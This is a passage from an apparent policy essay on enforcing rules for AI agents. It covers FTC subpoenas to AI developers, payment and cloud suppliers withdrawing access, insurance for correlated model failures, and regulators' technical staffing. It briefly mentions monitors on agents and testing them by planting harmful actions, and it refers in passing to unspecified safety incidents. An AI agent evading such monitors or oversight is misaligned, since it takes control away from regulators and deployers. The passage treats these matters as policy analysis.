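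The Federal Trade Commission can similarly act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a false attestation to customers could be enough for a case even if no law had required the company to sign it. For a first offence, the agency often cannot impose a fine and has to obtain an order instead, with fines if the company breaks it. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios later reported that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The subpoenas may be more useful than any eventual penalty, because they can produce internal records that no outside evaluator has been able to demand.

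All these actions come from the developers' home country. An Australian or Belgian authority could open its own case, but it might have trouble getting documents and witnesses from California. Governments would need agreements to share evidence about agents quickly, like those financial regulators already have for banks and traders.

### Withdrawing access

The company Spaceflight stopped an unlicensed satellite without a court order, and the model, cloud and payment companies that serve AI agents could stop an agent in the same way. They can act within minutes and in any country where they have customers. For the Belgian furniture retailer, losing its payment service would be a more immediate threat than a fine two years later.

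These companies are less reliable enforcers against large developers. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so the biggest cloud companies would be cutting off businesses they partly own. Spaceflight had much less to lose when it sealed one small satellite in a box. A deployer that loses its account with one supplier may also open one with another, or switch to an open-weight model on its own machines.

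Suppliers could also cut off customers wrongly. A payment company may drop a customer rather than spend time checking whether a complaint is true, and the customer may have no way to appeal. A supervisor could deal with both problems by publishing which permissions are valid and requiring suppliers to check before they serve an agent above a set threshold. If the supervisor suspended a permission, suppliers would have to stop serving the agent within a fixed time and would be protected from claims for doing so. The deployer could then appeal against the supervisor's decision instead of arguing with each supplier separately.

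### Who would price the insurance

Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims get paid when a deployer has no money. It could also encourage deployers to use spending caps and working monitors, if insurers charge less for agents that have them. A supervisor could set the amount of cover and let insurers set the premium, as the US government does for space launches.

For ordinary agents, that seems feasible. An insurer can estimate the losses the refund agent might cause from its daily limit of €3,000 and how long someone takes to notice a fault. Pricing cover for an agent with wide access to computer systems is much harder. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and claims against last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's. They would need the incident reports and near-miss totals that supervisors have barely begun to collect.

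Even with good data, many policyholders may depend on the same model. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance per year of a €20,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 100 claims a year, or €2 million, and the total rarely differs much from that. If all the shops use one model and have the loss at the same time, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €200 million in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs about a hundred times as much money available. It will charge more for the cover or refuse to offer it.

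One solution is to split the risk. Deployers would insure against their own mistakes, such as giving an agent too much access, and developers would have to cover faults in their models. A developer knows most about its model and is usually the only party that can fix it. Reinsurers, who insure insurers, could take some of the larger losses. A government would probably have to cover the largest, as the United States arranged to do for rocket launches. It would then have a financial reason to supervise, much as a launching state does. It should charge developers for this guarantee, because a free one would subsidise the riskiest companies.

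No insurance policy could compensate for the worst disasters that people fear from AI, and an insurer has little reason to price losses beyond the limit of its cover. For those risks, a supervisor still has to be able to refuse permission.

### Whether regulators have the staff

In 2018 Marco Caceres, an analyst at the consultancy Teal Group, told the Los Angeles Times that the FCC would need more money and staff to handle the expected increase in satellite applications. The Swarm case took nine months from discovery to settlement, although the company had clearly broken the rules and eventually admitted it. In the R2 Space case, the enforcement staff took almost two years to send their first letter. At that speed, an AI regulator might still be investigating a model after the developer had replaced it several times.

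The European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, policy specialists and administrative assistants as well as technical experts. They supervise general-purpose models for the whole Union, draft guidance and coordinate the national authorities, some of which will have to build technical teams almost from nothing.

Hiring more staff would not be enough unless some of them could read an agent's logs, plant harmful actions to test a monitor and recognise when a company's explanation makes no sense. People who can do this can earn far more at the companies they would be investigating. UK AISI has managed to recruit such people, but it is a research body and cannot fine anyone. California's attorney general can go to court but has no comparable laboratory.

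A government could give an enforcement agency the right to call on a technical institute's staff. It could pay for them with fees from developers and large deployers, as the FCC does with the companies it regulates. Smaller countries could share a team, since the same few developers supply most of the models and there is little point in 27 national authorities each learning to test them. The countries would have to agree beforehand that evidence from a joint investigation is valid in each of their courts. Otherwise a developer could make each country repeat the investigation.
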